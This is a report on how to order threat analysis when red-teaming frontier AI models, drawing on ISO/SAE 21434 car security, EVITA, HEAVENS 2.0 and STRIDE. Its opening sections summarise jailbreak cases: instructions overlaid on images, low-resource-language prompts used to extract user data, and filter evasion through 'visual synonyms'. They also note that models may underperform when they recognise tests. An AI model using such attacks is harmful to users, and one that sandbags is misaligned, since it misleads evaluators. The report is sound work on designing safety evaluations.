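# Risk-First and Exhaustive Threat Analysis: Automotive Security (ISO/SAE 21434) as a Template for Red-Teaming Frontier AI Models

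## Red-teaming for dangerous capabilities and why the order of analysis matters

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user to find serious failures. It has long been used in computer security, where red teams simulate attacks so that defenders can learn what protects a system in real operation (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025). Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute substantially to severe harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. The results influence what developers release and how. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could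 not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A red team has limited time, so it has to decide where to look. Car makers face a similar choice when they analyse how someone could attack a vehicle. They can judge the possible harms first and then search for ways to cause them, or list threats across the whole vehicle and rank them afterwards.

### What a red team is trying to find out

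"Red-teaming" refers to several tasks that need different tests. To measure what a model can do, testers try to draw out its full ability, usually before the developer has added safeguards. According to the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testers may use every available tool: further training of the model, careful prompting, and extra software to help it carry out tasks. The taxonomy also ties the test to a particular kind of misuser, such as someone who steals the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it heavily.

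Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could already do without it, and it cannot be determined from the model's abilities alone. In an uplift study, one group has access to the model and another has only web search. Both attempt the same steps of a task, and researchers compare how far they get. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises ordinary red-teaming because exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could make use of it.

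Red teams test safeguards later, once the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests or put filters around it. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round those defences. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the image generator DALL-E, whose filters against sexual content failed when testers used "visual synonyms". OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

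A good result on a safeguard test is weak evidence about a model's abilities, and vice versa. A model that refuses every request for malware may still be able to write it, and anyone who gets past the refusal can use that ability. A model may also comply with every request but give instructions that do not work.

Finding harms that nobody has listed requires open-ended testing, in which testers follow whatever seems odd. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice, and OpenAI then built defences and automated tests for that behaviour. According to Ahmad and colleagues, open-ended testers are free to try what they like, while testers in a structured exercise may receive set domains, threat models and a format for their findings. A developer can do structured testing without open-ended testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*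 (2025) grades developers' safety frameworks, the published policies on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. One framework scored zero for open-ended red-teaming, although it did provide for red-teaming by human experts.

### Why the search cannot be complete

A general-purpose model accepts almost any input, and each condition that can vary multiplies the number of combinations to test. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes cases from Microsoft's AI red team. One model that could read images usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when testers laid malicious instructions over a picture. In another operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal functions, planted instructions that produced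 a script to run those functions, and then executed the script to extract private user data. Language, tools and sequence all mattered, so a test of any one step alone could easily have missed the outcome.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a team wants to cover ten harmful tasks in twenty languages, with three forms of input (text, image and sound), four sets of tools, three levels of user skill and ten known jailbreaks. That is 10 × 20 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 10 = 72,000 combinations. If each task takes five steps, and a user can carry out each step in three ways, each combination has 3⁵ = 243 paths, for a total of about 17.5 million.

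One attempt per path would not be enough, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many attempts without a failure are needed to support a claim of safety. If a model produces harmful output in 1% of attempts, a team must make 299 independent attempts before the chance of seeing no failure falls below 5% (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). At 299 attempts each, testing the 72,000 combinations would take about 21.5 million attempts, and testing the 17.5 million paths would take more than five billion.

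The real task is smaller because many combinations duplicate one another. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other languages, though Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this holds for languages with less training data. So a team can test a few languages and assume that the others behave similarly. But a team that skips a combination also assumes, without testing it, that it contains no serious problem.

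A red-teaming exercise that finds no dangerous capability is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify a risk does not mean the risk is low, because the result depends on who is on the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes state-of-the-art methods for eliciting capabilities in its template for safety frameworks, so that developers do not underestimate what a model can do.

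Kaur calculates how much evidence a test provides when it finds no harmful outputs. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, that result is nearly fourteen times as likely at a true harmful-output rate of 1 in 200 as at 1 in 100. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000, which should hardly change anyone's mind about which rate is correct. Skilled testing can provide much more evidence than adding prompts. In one of Kaur's hypothetical cases, a campaign succeeds 90 percent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 percent of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both models, its failure provides no evidence about which one is being tested.

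### Harm, threat, attack path and risk

A burglary illustrates the vocabulary. A family keeps a grandmother's ring in a bedroom drawer. The harm is the loss of the ring, however it happens. The threat is that someone takes it without permission. An attack path is an ordered set of steps for taking it, such as climbing on the bin, opening the bathroom window, crossing the landing and opening the drawer. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If the windows have bars, the ring may be at low risk even though it is irreplaceable. A cheap bicycle in an unlocked shed is much more likely to be stolen, but the loss would be small.

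With an AI model, the harm might be that a hospital's computers stop working, and the threat might be that someone uses the model to break into them. The attack path would then include the tasks the model does for the intruder, such as finding a software flaw and writing code to exploit it.

In risk-last analysis, analysts identify threats across the whole system and then rank them. The family would list what a thief could do at every door, window and cupboard, then sort the list. In risk-first analysis, analysts first judge which assets or harms matter most, then look only or mainly for threats related to those. The family would start from the ring and ask how anyone could reach it.

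Risk-last analysts spend time on threats they later discard, according to *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, a comparison of both approaches in the car industry by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues. Risk-first analysts depend on their initial judgement of what matters, and no later step reveals a mistake in it. If the family forgets that an old laptop holds its bank passwords, for example, nobody inspects the window of the room where the laptop is kept.

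Much testing of AI models already starts with some ranking of risks. Ahmad and colleagues describe choosing the areas of a red-teaming campaign beforehand by asking what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also starts from identified risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers write scenarios of how each risk could occur and run evaluations aimed at each one.

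### Order and coverage

People often confuse the order of a risk analysis, meaning when analysts judge risk, with its coverage, meaning how completely they list the attack paths. A family protecting its home can put the ring first and still list every route to the bedroom drawer, while a family that starts at the front door without ranking anything may stop after the ground floor.

The same holds for a red team. It might decide that help with cyberattacks matters more than help with fraud, and then try to list every point at which a model could assist an intruder. Another team might make the same decision but try only thirty prompts. Both are working risk-first, but if the second team misses a way the model could help with a cyberattack, its coverage was inadequate. If both teams miss a serious kind of fraud, the problem is how they ranked the risks and where they set the cutoff for testing.

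The order of analysis matters because teams stop before they have listed every path. If a team could list them all, both procedures would produce the same list, and order would affect only which paths it found first. Tuma and colleagues note that complete coverage is hard to reach by hand under time pressure and that analysts often overlook threats even with a systematic method.

Their study also shows how easily the two questions get mixed together. It compares STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threat types, with a risk-first version called eSTRIDE. One of the systems studied is a phone app that updates a truck's software. In the worked example, analysts using eSTRIDE first give high priority to the software's integrity (protection from tampering) and low priority to its secrecy and availability. They then follow the software from the storage server to the truck's control unit, skipping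 threats that could only expose it or block access to it. They search thoroughly for the threats that remain in scope and barely look for others. Since eSTRIDE changes both the order and the coverage of the analysis, a difference in results between the two techniques does not by itself show which change produced it.

### Car security as a candidate template

Car security has a standard for threat analysis, ISO/SAE 21434, and UN Regulation No. 155 makes managing cyber risk a condition of approval for new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. In field studies, industry teams have also analysed the same system in each order. No published work seems to apply ISO/SAE 21434 to dangerous-capability testing, so parallels between the two fields are this report's own analogies unless a source is named.

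People disagree about what AI testers should learn from carmakers. Some think testers should list threats across the whole system before ranking any, because nobody can tell in advance where the serious ones are. Others think testers should rank harms first, because time is short and most threats on a long list will turn out not to matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend something close to this for AI products, starting from the possible impacts and working backwards to the ways an adversary could achieve them.

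The remaining view is that the choice between the two orders does not matter, because a procedure designed for a vehicle with known parts and a known purpose does not fit a model that people can use for almost anything. Sinha and colleagues describe, and reject, a related position about cybersecurity in general: that AI systems are fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that forcing AI red-teaming into cybersecurity methods would impose the wrong structure at a time of rapid change.

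## How ISO/SAE 21434 structures a threat analysis

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, is the car industry's cybersecurity standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, jointly published it in August 2021 to replace an SAE guidebook from 2016. It sets requirements for the electronic systems of series-production vehicles, from the first concept until support ends, but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. One clause describes threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers work out what harm an attack on part of a vehicle could do and how easily someone could carry it out.

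Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, point out that that clause specifies what engineers should produce but not how, and does not define the rating levels exactly. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, report that most car companies use their own adaptations. They base this on several years of industry projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven companies.

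### UN Regulation No. 155

Using the standard is voluntary, but in most large car markets UN Regulation No. 155 makes assessing cyber risk a condition of type approval, which a manufacturer needs before it can sell a new vehicle type. The manufacturer must document a risk assessment for the entire vehicle and its supply chain. *Automotive Cybersecurity* (Lautenbach, 2025) lists the other main conditions: the manufacturer must have appropriate security measures, be able to detect and respond to attacks, and log data for later investigations. The regulation has applied in full since July 2024 and binds at least 54 countries, including the European Union, Japan, Australia and South Korea.

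According to Grimm and colleagues, a UN interpretation document treats compliance with ISO/SAE 21434 as a good way to meet at least part of the regulation. But the regulation goes further than the standard in places. For instance, it requires a process for keeping the risk assessment current, while the standard gives little guidance on when to update a finished TARA.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer's risk assessment must consider. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) mentions three entries that concern hardware: extraction of cryptographic keys, debug ports left over from development, and manipulation of the electronics. The list is a minimum, so a manufacturer must assess leftover debug ports even if nobody on its team would have thought of them, though it may decide that they pose little risk. The list only helps with threats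 that its drafters foresaw.

### Assets, damage scenarios and threat scenarios

The following example shows how the steps fit together for a truck whose driver updates its software by phone. The truck resembles one of the systems that Tuma and colleagues studied, but the details and ratings are illustrative. The driver's app downloads new software from the manufacturer's server and sends it over WiFi to a dongle plugged into the truck. The dongle passes it to the electronic control unit (a small computer) that manages the engine.

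Before the TARA starts, engineers define the item, which is the component or set of components that carries out a vehicle function. They describe its boundary, functions and preliminary architecture, along with their assumptions about its surroundings. In this case the item is the dongle and the control unit. The phone and the server are outside it because the standard's scope ends at the vehicle, although engineers may take external systems into account.

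Engineers also have to choose a level of detail. In *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0*, Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) advise them to look at the overall flow of data and leave individual signals for later, since most vehicles have tens of thousands of signals on their internal networks.

The analysis starts by identifying assets. An asset is anything of value with a security property worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. The truck's engine software is an asset, and its integrity matters because the software controls the engine.

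Engineers then ask what would happen if an asset lost one of its properties. The answer is a damage scenario, which the standard defines as an "adverse consequence involving a vehicle or vehicle function and affecting a road user". For the truck, the engine could suddenly lose power on a motorway, causing a car to run into the back of it. The scenario doesn't mention dongles, passwords or attackers. Breier and Hou insist that harm be rated separately from the attack, so a sophisticated laboratory attack on something of little value is still a low-impact scenario.

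A threat scenario states what could compromise the asset and cause the damage. In this example, someone replaces the engine software with an altered version. Breier and Hou leave techniques out of this step too, so they would write that a secret key loses its confidentiality and save the method of extracting it for the attack path. Engineers can collect threat scenarios in an expert group discussion or with a systematic method such as STRIDE. One threat scenario can lead to several damage scenarios. For example, the altered software might also reach hundreds of trucks and cut their power on the same morning.

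### Rating the impact

Engineers rate each damage scenario for its safety, financial, operational and privacy impact. Each rating is negligible, moderate, major or severe. The safety rating has to follow ISO 26262, the industry's standard for accidental failures.

The ratings concern harm to road users, including pedestrians and vehicle owners as well as drivers. Lautenbach and colleagues explain that this is because different organisations analysing the same system should get similar results, which is easier if they all rate harm to the same people. A company can still add other categories, such as its own financial losses.

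For the single truck, suppose the team rates safety and operational impact as major, financial impact as moderate and privacy impact as negligible. If the team uses the highest of the four ratings, the damage scenario is major. The team rates the loss of power across the fleet as severe, because several crashes at once make deaths more likely.

### Attack paths and how feasible they are

Engineers next look for the attack paths that could realise each threat scenario. Abouelnaga and Jakobs say the standard allows either a top-down or a bottom-up search. In a top-down search, engineers start from the threat scenario and ask what an attacker would have to do to bring it about, then what each of those actions would require, building an attack tree as they go. In a bottom-up search, they start from known weaknesses and ask what an attacker could reach from each one.

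In the truck case, a top-down search starts from the altered software in the control unit and works back to the places where it could enter. One is the manufacturer's server, where an intruder could swap the file that the drivers' apps distribute. A bottom-up search might start from the fact that every dongle ships with the same WiFi password. An attacker at a rest stop could use it to join the dongle's network and send altered software straight to the control unit, which in this example does not check where software comes from.

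Some methods do not identify attack paths. In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) criticise threat-modelling methods in the car industry for listing isolated threats without regard to the vehicle's design. They argue that without the steps between an outside interface and the asset, the feasibility rating and the risk value may be inaccurate.

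Each path receives an attack feasibility rating of high, medium, low or very low. The standard does not prescribe a way of arriving at it, but Annex G offers three examples. The most detailed one measures attack potential, meaning the effort and resources that an attacker needs. Engineers score five factors and add up the points, so a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou reproduce the example values:

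| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 day 0; up to 1 week 1; up to 1 month 4; up to 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |
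| Feasibility by total | 0–13 high; 14–19 medium; 20–24 low; 25 and over very low |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and using it. The window of opportunity reflects the kind of access an attacker needs and how long that access lasts. Points for elapsed time rise unevenly. Going from one month to six adds 13 points, which can move an attack path's feasibility rating from high to low or from medium to very low.

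With illustrative scores, the two paths to the truck's engine software look like this:

| Factor | Through the dongle | Through the server |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to 1 week (1) | up to 6 months (17) |
| Specialist expertise | proficient (3) | expert (6) |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted (3) | confidential (7) |
| Window of opportunity | moderate (4) | unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | standard (0) | standard (0) |
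| Total and rating | 11, high | 30, very low |

The attacker at the rest stop has to be near the truck while the dongle is on, which adds four points, but the rest of the attack is easy. The server is always online, but breaking into it takes months and inside information.

The simplest scale in Annex G uses only the attack vector, meaning how close the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. This scale reverses the ranking of the two paths. The server path rates high because the attacker can be anywhere, and the dongle path rates medium because WiFi has a short range. A team that works on the easiest path first would therefore start with a different path depending on which of the standard's example scales it used.

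The remaining scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a widely used way of grading software flaws. Engineers assign numbers to attack vector (V), attack complexity (C), privileges required (P) and user interaction (U), then calculate E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U. A result of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility. Breier and Hou show that an attack needing physical access cannot score above 0.91, however easy it is in other respects. Both simpler scales therefore give an open debug port the same rating as a key locked inside a hardened chip.

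### From ratings to a decision

The risk value is a whole number from 1 to 5 that combines impact and feasibility. When several paths realise the same threat scenario, the threat can take the feasibility rating of its easiest path, as in an example the standard gives, because an attacker has no reason to choose a harder one. In the truck case, the threat takes the dongle path's feasibility rating of high. Combined with a major impact, this gives a risk value of 4 in the standard's example matrix.

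The rule needs care when attack paths can cause different amounts of harm. The rest-stop attacker can reach one truck, while an intruder on the server can reach them all. If the team rates the two scenarios separately, the fleet-wide one combines severe impact with very low feasibility, which gives a value of 2 in the example matrix. If the team treats them as one threat scenario, it may combine the easy path's feasibility with the server attack's severe impact and get a much higher value for an attack that nobody can carry out.

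Under Breier and Hou's stricter test, one path makes another irrelevant only if it can cause every damage scenario the other can and is no harder on any of the five factors. The dongle path fails both conditions because it cannot reach the fleet and needs a narrower window of opportunity. The team should keep the server path on its list and write a separate threat scenario for it.

Finally, the manufacturer decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by removing its source, reduce it with security controls, share it with another party (for example, through insurance), or retain it. To reduce a risk, the manufacturer writes a cybersecurity goal, a high-level requirement that engineers break down into detailed ones. If it shares or retains a risk, it records a cybersecurity claim that explains why this is acceptable. The standard leaves the threshold for acceptable risk to the manufacturer.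 Lautenbach and colleagues suggest that risk values of 1 and 2 are acceptable in most cases.

With a risk value of 4, the truck team would want to reduce the risk. It could set a goal that the control unit installs only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. The attacker at the rest stop would then need the manufacturer's secret signing key. If that raises the scores to 17 for elapsed time, 6 for expertise and 11 for knowledge, the total goes from 11 to 38. The attack path's feasibility drops to very low, and the risk value for a single truck falls from 4 to 1. The team could retain the remaining risk and record the assumption that the key stays secret. If the key leaks, the team has to reopen the decision.

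### Is the standard risk-first?

ISO/SAE 21434 is only partly risk-first. Engineers following it name the harms early, and its definition of a threat scenario refers to a damage scenario. At this point they drop any weakness that could never affect a road user, however interesting it may be technically. But risk-first analysts also rank the harms before they look for threats, which the standard does not require. Its list of activities puts identifying threat scenarios before rating the impact, and analysing attack paths after both. The contents page of the earlier draft, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2020), has the same order.

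ISO/SAE call the TARA activities "modular methods", and engineers can use them at any point in a component's life, which suggests that this order is not strictly binding. In the introduction to the published standard, ISO/SAE also state that the overview diagram does not prescribe a sequence, but that remark is about the whole document, from company policy to decommissioning, so it does not settle the order of steps inside a TARA.

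The activities also depend on one another less than a numbered list suggests. Engineers need only a damage scenario to rate impact, but to rate feasibility they need an attack path, which requires a threat scenario. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore describe the TARA as two processes, one ending in an impact rating and the other in a feasibility rating, whose results are combined into the risk value. A team could finish the impact process before looking for any threats, or list every threat first and work out the harms from that list.

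The standard is less clear about what a team may skip. Lautenbach and colleagues read it as requiring attack path analysis, even though this makes a TARA much more time-consuming. On that reading, a risk-first team can start with the paths to severe harm, but it would find it harder to defend a plan that never examines the paths to lesser harms.

Bottom-up analysis provides a check on a poor initial ranking. If engineers find a weakness in a vehicle already on the road and no attack path in the TARA uses it, Grimm and colleagues treat this as a sign that the team overlooked a threat. If an incident matches no known damage scenario, they would add one, and possibly a new threat scenario.

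AI testers can use the standard to separate harms, threats and attack paths and to combine two ratings into one, but even if they followed it exactly, they would still have to decide where to start looking.

### How EVITA and HEAVENS 2.0 fill in the method

The research projects EVITA and HEAVENS both began before the standard existed, and each produced a complete method for analysing vehicle threats. The two methods have opposite starting points.

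EVITA analysts start from an attacker's possible motives, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs say include harming a driver, making money, getting through traffic faster and mass terrorism. The analysts put an attack goal at the root of a tree and split it into objectives, then methods, and finally attacks on particular assets. They can rate an objective's severity before working out how an attacker could achieve it, so EVITA suits risk-first analysis.

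In one of Abouelnaga and Jakobs's examples, the attacker wants to slow other vehicles with false speed limits. On EVITA's severity scale of 0 to 4, this scores 2 for safety, 2 for financial loss, 4 for operation and 0 for privacy. Feasibility is rated from 1 to 5. The method takes the rating of the easiest asset attack if any one is enough, and of the hardest if the attacker needs all of them. Influencing the roadside equipment gets a 5, and impersonating the authority that sets the limits gets a 2.

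EVITA assigns a separate risk level to each type of impact. On its scale from R0 to R7+, the roadside method is R5 for safety, R4 for financial loss and R6 for operation. The safety ratings also depend on how well a driver could still avoid an accident. Severity increases with the number of vehicles affected, so light injuries across several vehicles score the same as severe injuries in one. An attack on a fleet of trucks would therefore score higher than an attack on one truck, without needing a separate scenario.

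HEAVENS 2.0 is an update of the HEAVENS method, which influenced ISO/SAE 21434. Lautenbach and colleagues made 17 changes, 12 of them to close gaps with the standard, and describe the result as fully compliant. In HEAVENS 2.0, analysts draw a diagram of how data flows through the item and use STRIDE to list threats to its assets. They then identify damage scenarios by grouping the consequences of those threats. Lautenbach and colleagues chose this order because they expect it to make analysts less likely to miss an important scenario. If they are right about compliance, the standard allows analysts to identify threats before damage scenarios.

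One analysis applies the method to a truck's speed limiter. For the engine control unit, the analysts list four threats: forged input signals, altered software, altered settings and denial of service. These lead to two damage scenarios, in which the truck slows down when it should not, or fails to slow down when it should. The first scenario has five attack paths. To rate its impact, the analysts score each impact category 0, 1, 10 or 100, including one they added for the fleet owner's losses. They multiply the scores by weights, add them up and divide by the highest possible total. The result is 210/2,300, or about 0.09, which counts as major. The three threats behind this scenario get risk values of 5, 5 and 3.

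A list of every threat to every asset gets long, and users of the original HEAVENS complained about wasting effort on threats that turned out to have little impact. HEAVENS 2.0 starts by enumerating threats but lets analysts sort them roughly in a quick first pass, rating any remote attack as highly feasible and any physical attack as low in feasibility. They can then return to the highest risks and rate them in full.

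HEAVENS 2.0 also leaves out elapsed time, on the argument that the other four factors already reflect it. In the phone-update case, with the same illustrative judgements and equal weights, the dongle path scores 0.75 out of 1 and the server path 0.67, and both count as medium. The risk value for the single truck stays at 4, but the value for the fleet-wide attack rises from 2 on the standard's example scales to 5, mostly because HEAVENS 2.0 doesn't count the months the attacker would need.

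### Assurance levels and the revision of the standard

The standard's cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) indicate how thoroughly engineers should check that a defence works, which a risk value does not show. An annex to the standard introduces CALs, and a follow-up document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, develops them further. According to *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025), engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal based on impact and attack vector. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements.

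The assurance level determines the breadth and depth of the work. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, gives examples from the draft. Breadth is which checks engineers carry out, such as interface tests, penetration tests or fuzzing (feeding a component large amounts of malformed input). Depth is how they choose the test cases, for example by trying values at the edge of the permitted range or guessing from experience where errors are likely. Wooderson also suggests tying the levels to the assessor's independence. The lowest level would require no assessment, the second an assessor from outside the team with a different direct superior, and the third an assessor whose management, resources and release authority are separate from the department's.

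Assurance levels let a manufacturer list threats across the whole vehicle and then test intensively only where the goals have high levels. A weakness is that the levels depend on the earlier ratings. In the standard's example, goals about physical attacks always get the lowest level available for their impact. Breier and Hou object that this gives little scrutiny to hardware attacks that researchers have already demonstrated on real components.

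PAS 8475 also introduces targeted attack feasibility, the feasibility rating an attack should have once the defences are in place. A manufacturer could use it to specify that installing unsigned software on the truck's control unit must have very low feasibility, and leave the design to the unit's supplier.

The document is late. In December 2025 Wooderson expected publication in the first quarter of 2026, but *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, still shows a draft dated July 2026. In October 2026 Breier and Hou described the document as under publication. The British standards body BSI lists its companion, a technical report on testing and validation (ISO/SAE TR 8477), as published.

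Work on a second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 has been slower to start, partly because of these two projects. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years, so the 2021 text will probably remain current until 2029 or later. The joint working group has decided to keep the scope and structure, merge in the report on testing, and add guidance on carrying out a TARA from different positions, such as a supplier's. It plans to include at least two worked examples so that readers don't treat a single one as a blueprint. External systems will stay out of scope, so the server and the phone in the truck case will still fall under other standards.

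## The case for enumerating threats before ranking them

Most of the case for listing threats first comes from software security. Since 1999, Microsoft has had written methods for threat modelling, the methodical search of a design for security problems. Early sessions relied largely on brainstorming. Adam Shostack, who was responsible for the method there, writes in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that brainstorming may work for experts, but even they leave gaps and get results that are hard to repeat. Microsoft replaced it with STRIDE per element, in which a team goes through every part of a system and considers a fixed set of threat types for each. The idea came from an unpublished analysis of past vulnerabilities, which suggested that each kind of component tends to face the same few threats.

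### How STRIDE per element works

In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues work through the example of a company whose salespeople send accounting files to a server for analysis. Analysts begin by drawing a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. Processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, data flows carry data between the other elements, and external entities are people or systems outside the team's control. Dotted lines called trust boundaries mark where one side should not automatically trust the other, such as between the server and the salespeople's laptops.

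A mistake in the diagram affects the rest of the analysis. The first draft shows data entering the analysis database but nothing reading it, because the customer had not mentioned a reader. Hernan and colleagues add the missing reader, since nobody will look for threats to something that isn't on the diagram.

The team then goes to each element in turn and looks up which of the six threat types apply to it:

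| Threat type | What the attacker does | Where analysts look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Impersonates a person or system | Processes, external entities |
| Tampering | Alters data or code | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Denies having done something | Processes, external entities, logs |
| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Processes, data flows, data stores |
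| Denial of service | Blocks or slows the service | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | Processes |

Leaving logs aside, a process needs six checks, a data flow or data store three, and an external entity two. An illustrative diagram of 42 elements, with 7 processes, 20 data flows, 8 data stores and 7 external entities, would therefore need 7 × 6 + 20 × 3 + 8 × 3 + 7 × 2 = 140 checks. Shostack (2014), in a passage cut from *Threat Modeling*, counts 3.5 threats per data store, presumably because some stores are logs, which would raise the total to 144. He later simplified this to about five threats per element. That would give 210 here, which is far too many because nearly half the elements are data flows, with only three checks each. Microsoft's diagrams typically had between 10 and 150 elements, and a diagram of 150 with the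 same mix would need 500 checks.

Each check is only a prompt, and the team still has to work out how an attack could happen in this system. Hernan and colleagues use threat trees, which set out known ways of carrying out each type of threat. For tampering with the sales data in transit, one question in the tree is whether the system can detect a replay, in which someone resends a valid message. Nobody had thought of replays until that question came up. Two salespeople competing for a trip to Hawaii would each have a motive to submit the same sales twice.

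The team ranks threats at the end, when it decides what to do about each one. Microsoft prefers to redesign the system, then to use a standard defence, then to build a special one, and lastly to accept the risk. Some judgement about risk is needed earlier, since Hernan and colleagues would spend more time on a data flow that crosses the internet than on one inside the server, but they would examine both. Shostack distrusts attempts to make the ranking more precise. He objects that DREAD, a scoring scheme Microsoft once added, gave numbers without defining their scales, so a judgement could be mistaken for a calculation.

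### Why find threats before judging them

A team that ranks threats before listing them has to judge the importance of threats it has not yet found. In the sales example, the server also stores a list of the company's salespeople, which a quick ranking would probably place near the bottom. Hernan and colleagues point out that competitors might want it, as might insiders if layoffs are coming. They advise analysts to assume that someone will want the data, even when the analysts cannot imagine why. They also warn that designers who are far from their customers struggle to know which risks those customers would tolerate.

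The replay attack is a weaker example than it appears, because a risk-first team would very likely have prioritized the accuracy of the sales figures, followed that data from laptop to server, and reached the same question in the threat tree. Listing threats first has a clearer advantage when the asset seems unimportant.

Enumerating threats first also helps when minor threats combine into a serious one. An attacker who learns where a program keeps certain variables in memory has done little damage, but Hernan and colleagues note that this knowledge can enable a much worse attack. Something similar could happen to the truck in the ISO/SAE 21434 example. Suppose the team gives low priority to keeping the truck's software secret and skips every threat that could only expose it. If the software contains the dongles' shared WiFi password, anyone who reads it can carry out the rest-stop attack,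 and the team will have skipped the threat that made it possible.

Analysts can only notice such a combination if they have listed the threats that make it up, but a full list does not reveal combinations automatically. With 140 threats there are 9,730 possible pairs, which no team will examine by hand. Hernan and colleagues advise against trying to trace every follow-on consequence, and they admit that parts which each resist spoofing may become vulnerable when combined.

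Enumerating threats also leaves a record that others can review. If a threat is missing from a brainstormed list, a reviewer cannot tell whether the team rejected it or never thought of it. With STRIDE per element, the reviewer can see which checks the team skipped. The team also knows when to stop because, according to Microsoft's *threat modeling from the front lines* (2012), it continues until it has dealt with every applicable threat type for every element. Shostack, in *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, compares a finished pass to checking that all the doors and windows have locks. That may be enough, but it does not show whether someone could pick the locks.

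Novices can also follow a checklist. Shostack found that the advice to "think like an attacker" meant nothing to many engineers, and he compares it to telling security experts to think like a professional chef. He assumed that most people doing threat modelling at Microsoft had had at most two hours of training in it over several years, while some earlier methods had as many as eleven steps. Microsoft's *stride chart* (2007), a post about teaching the method, reports that the company's trainers found brainstorming worked much better with some structure.

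All this evidence comes from people who developed or taught the method. The 2012 post reports insecure designs in every customer engagement over about nine months. This is impressive, but a team that ranked threats first might have found them too. Shostack claims only that the approach is useful, and says that its table of threats reflects the kinds of flaw that Microsoft issues updates for. Other organisations might need a different table. An AI developer certainly would, and it has a much shorter history of incidents to build one from.

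### Shostack's argument against starting from assets

ISO/SAE 21434 and most risk-first methods begin with assets. In *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, Shostack argues that starting there usually doesn't help, though it seems like common sense. Shostack (2014) quotes the passage in *Should I Start Threat Modeling from Assets?* and defends it against a reviewer, Gunnar Peterson.

His main point is that no fixed series of steps leads from an asset to the threats against it. At best, a list of assets helps analysts decide what to look for in a model of the system, so they might as well start by making the model. They will need a method such as STRIDE either way. Assets can help them prioritise threats later, but that is not a reason to start with them.

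Shostack's example is a retail bank, whose most valuable asset is money. Money moves between accounts only in the general ledger, often an old mainframe system, so an asset-based analysis would start there. But nearly everything the bank runs has some access to the ledger, including its website, card systems and tax programs. Even systems that look read-only can often move money. By the time analysts have listed every route to the ledger, they have more or less drawn a diagram of the bank's software. This costs more than diagramming the software directly, because they need extra people to explain the business processes.

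The word "asset" is also ambiguous. In *Assets, Again*, Shostack distinguishes things the owner wants to protect, things attackers want, and stepping stones. A password is a stepping stone, and analysts cannot judge its importance until they know what an attacker could reach with it.

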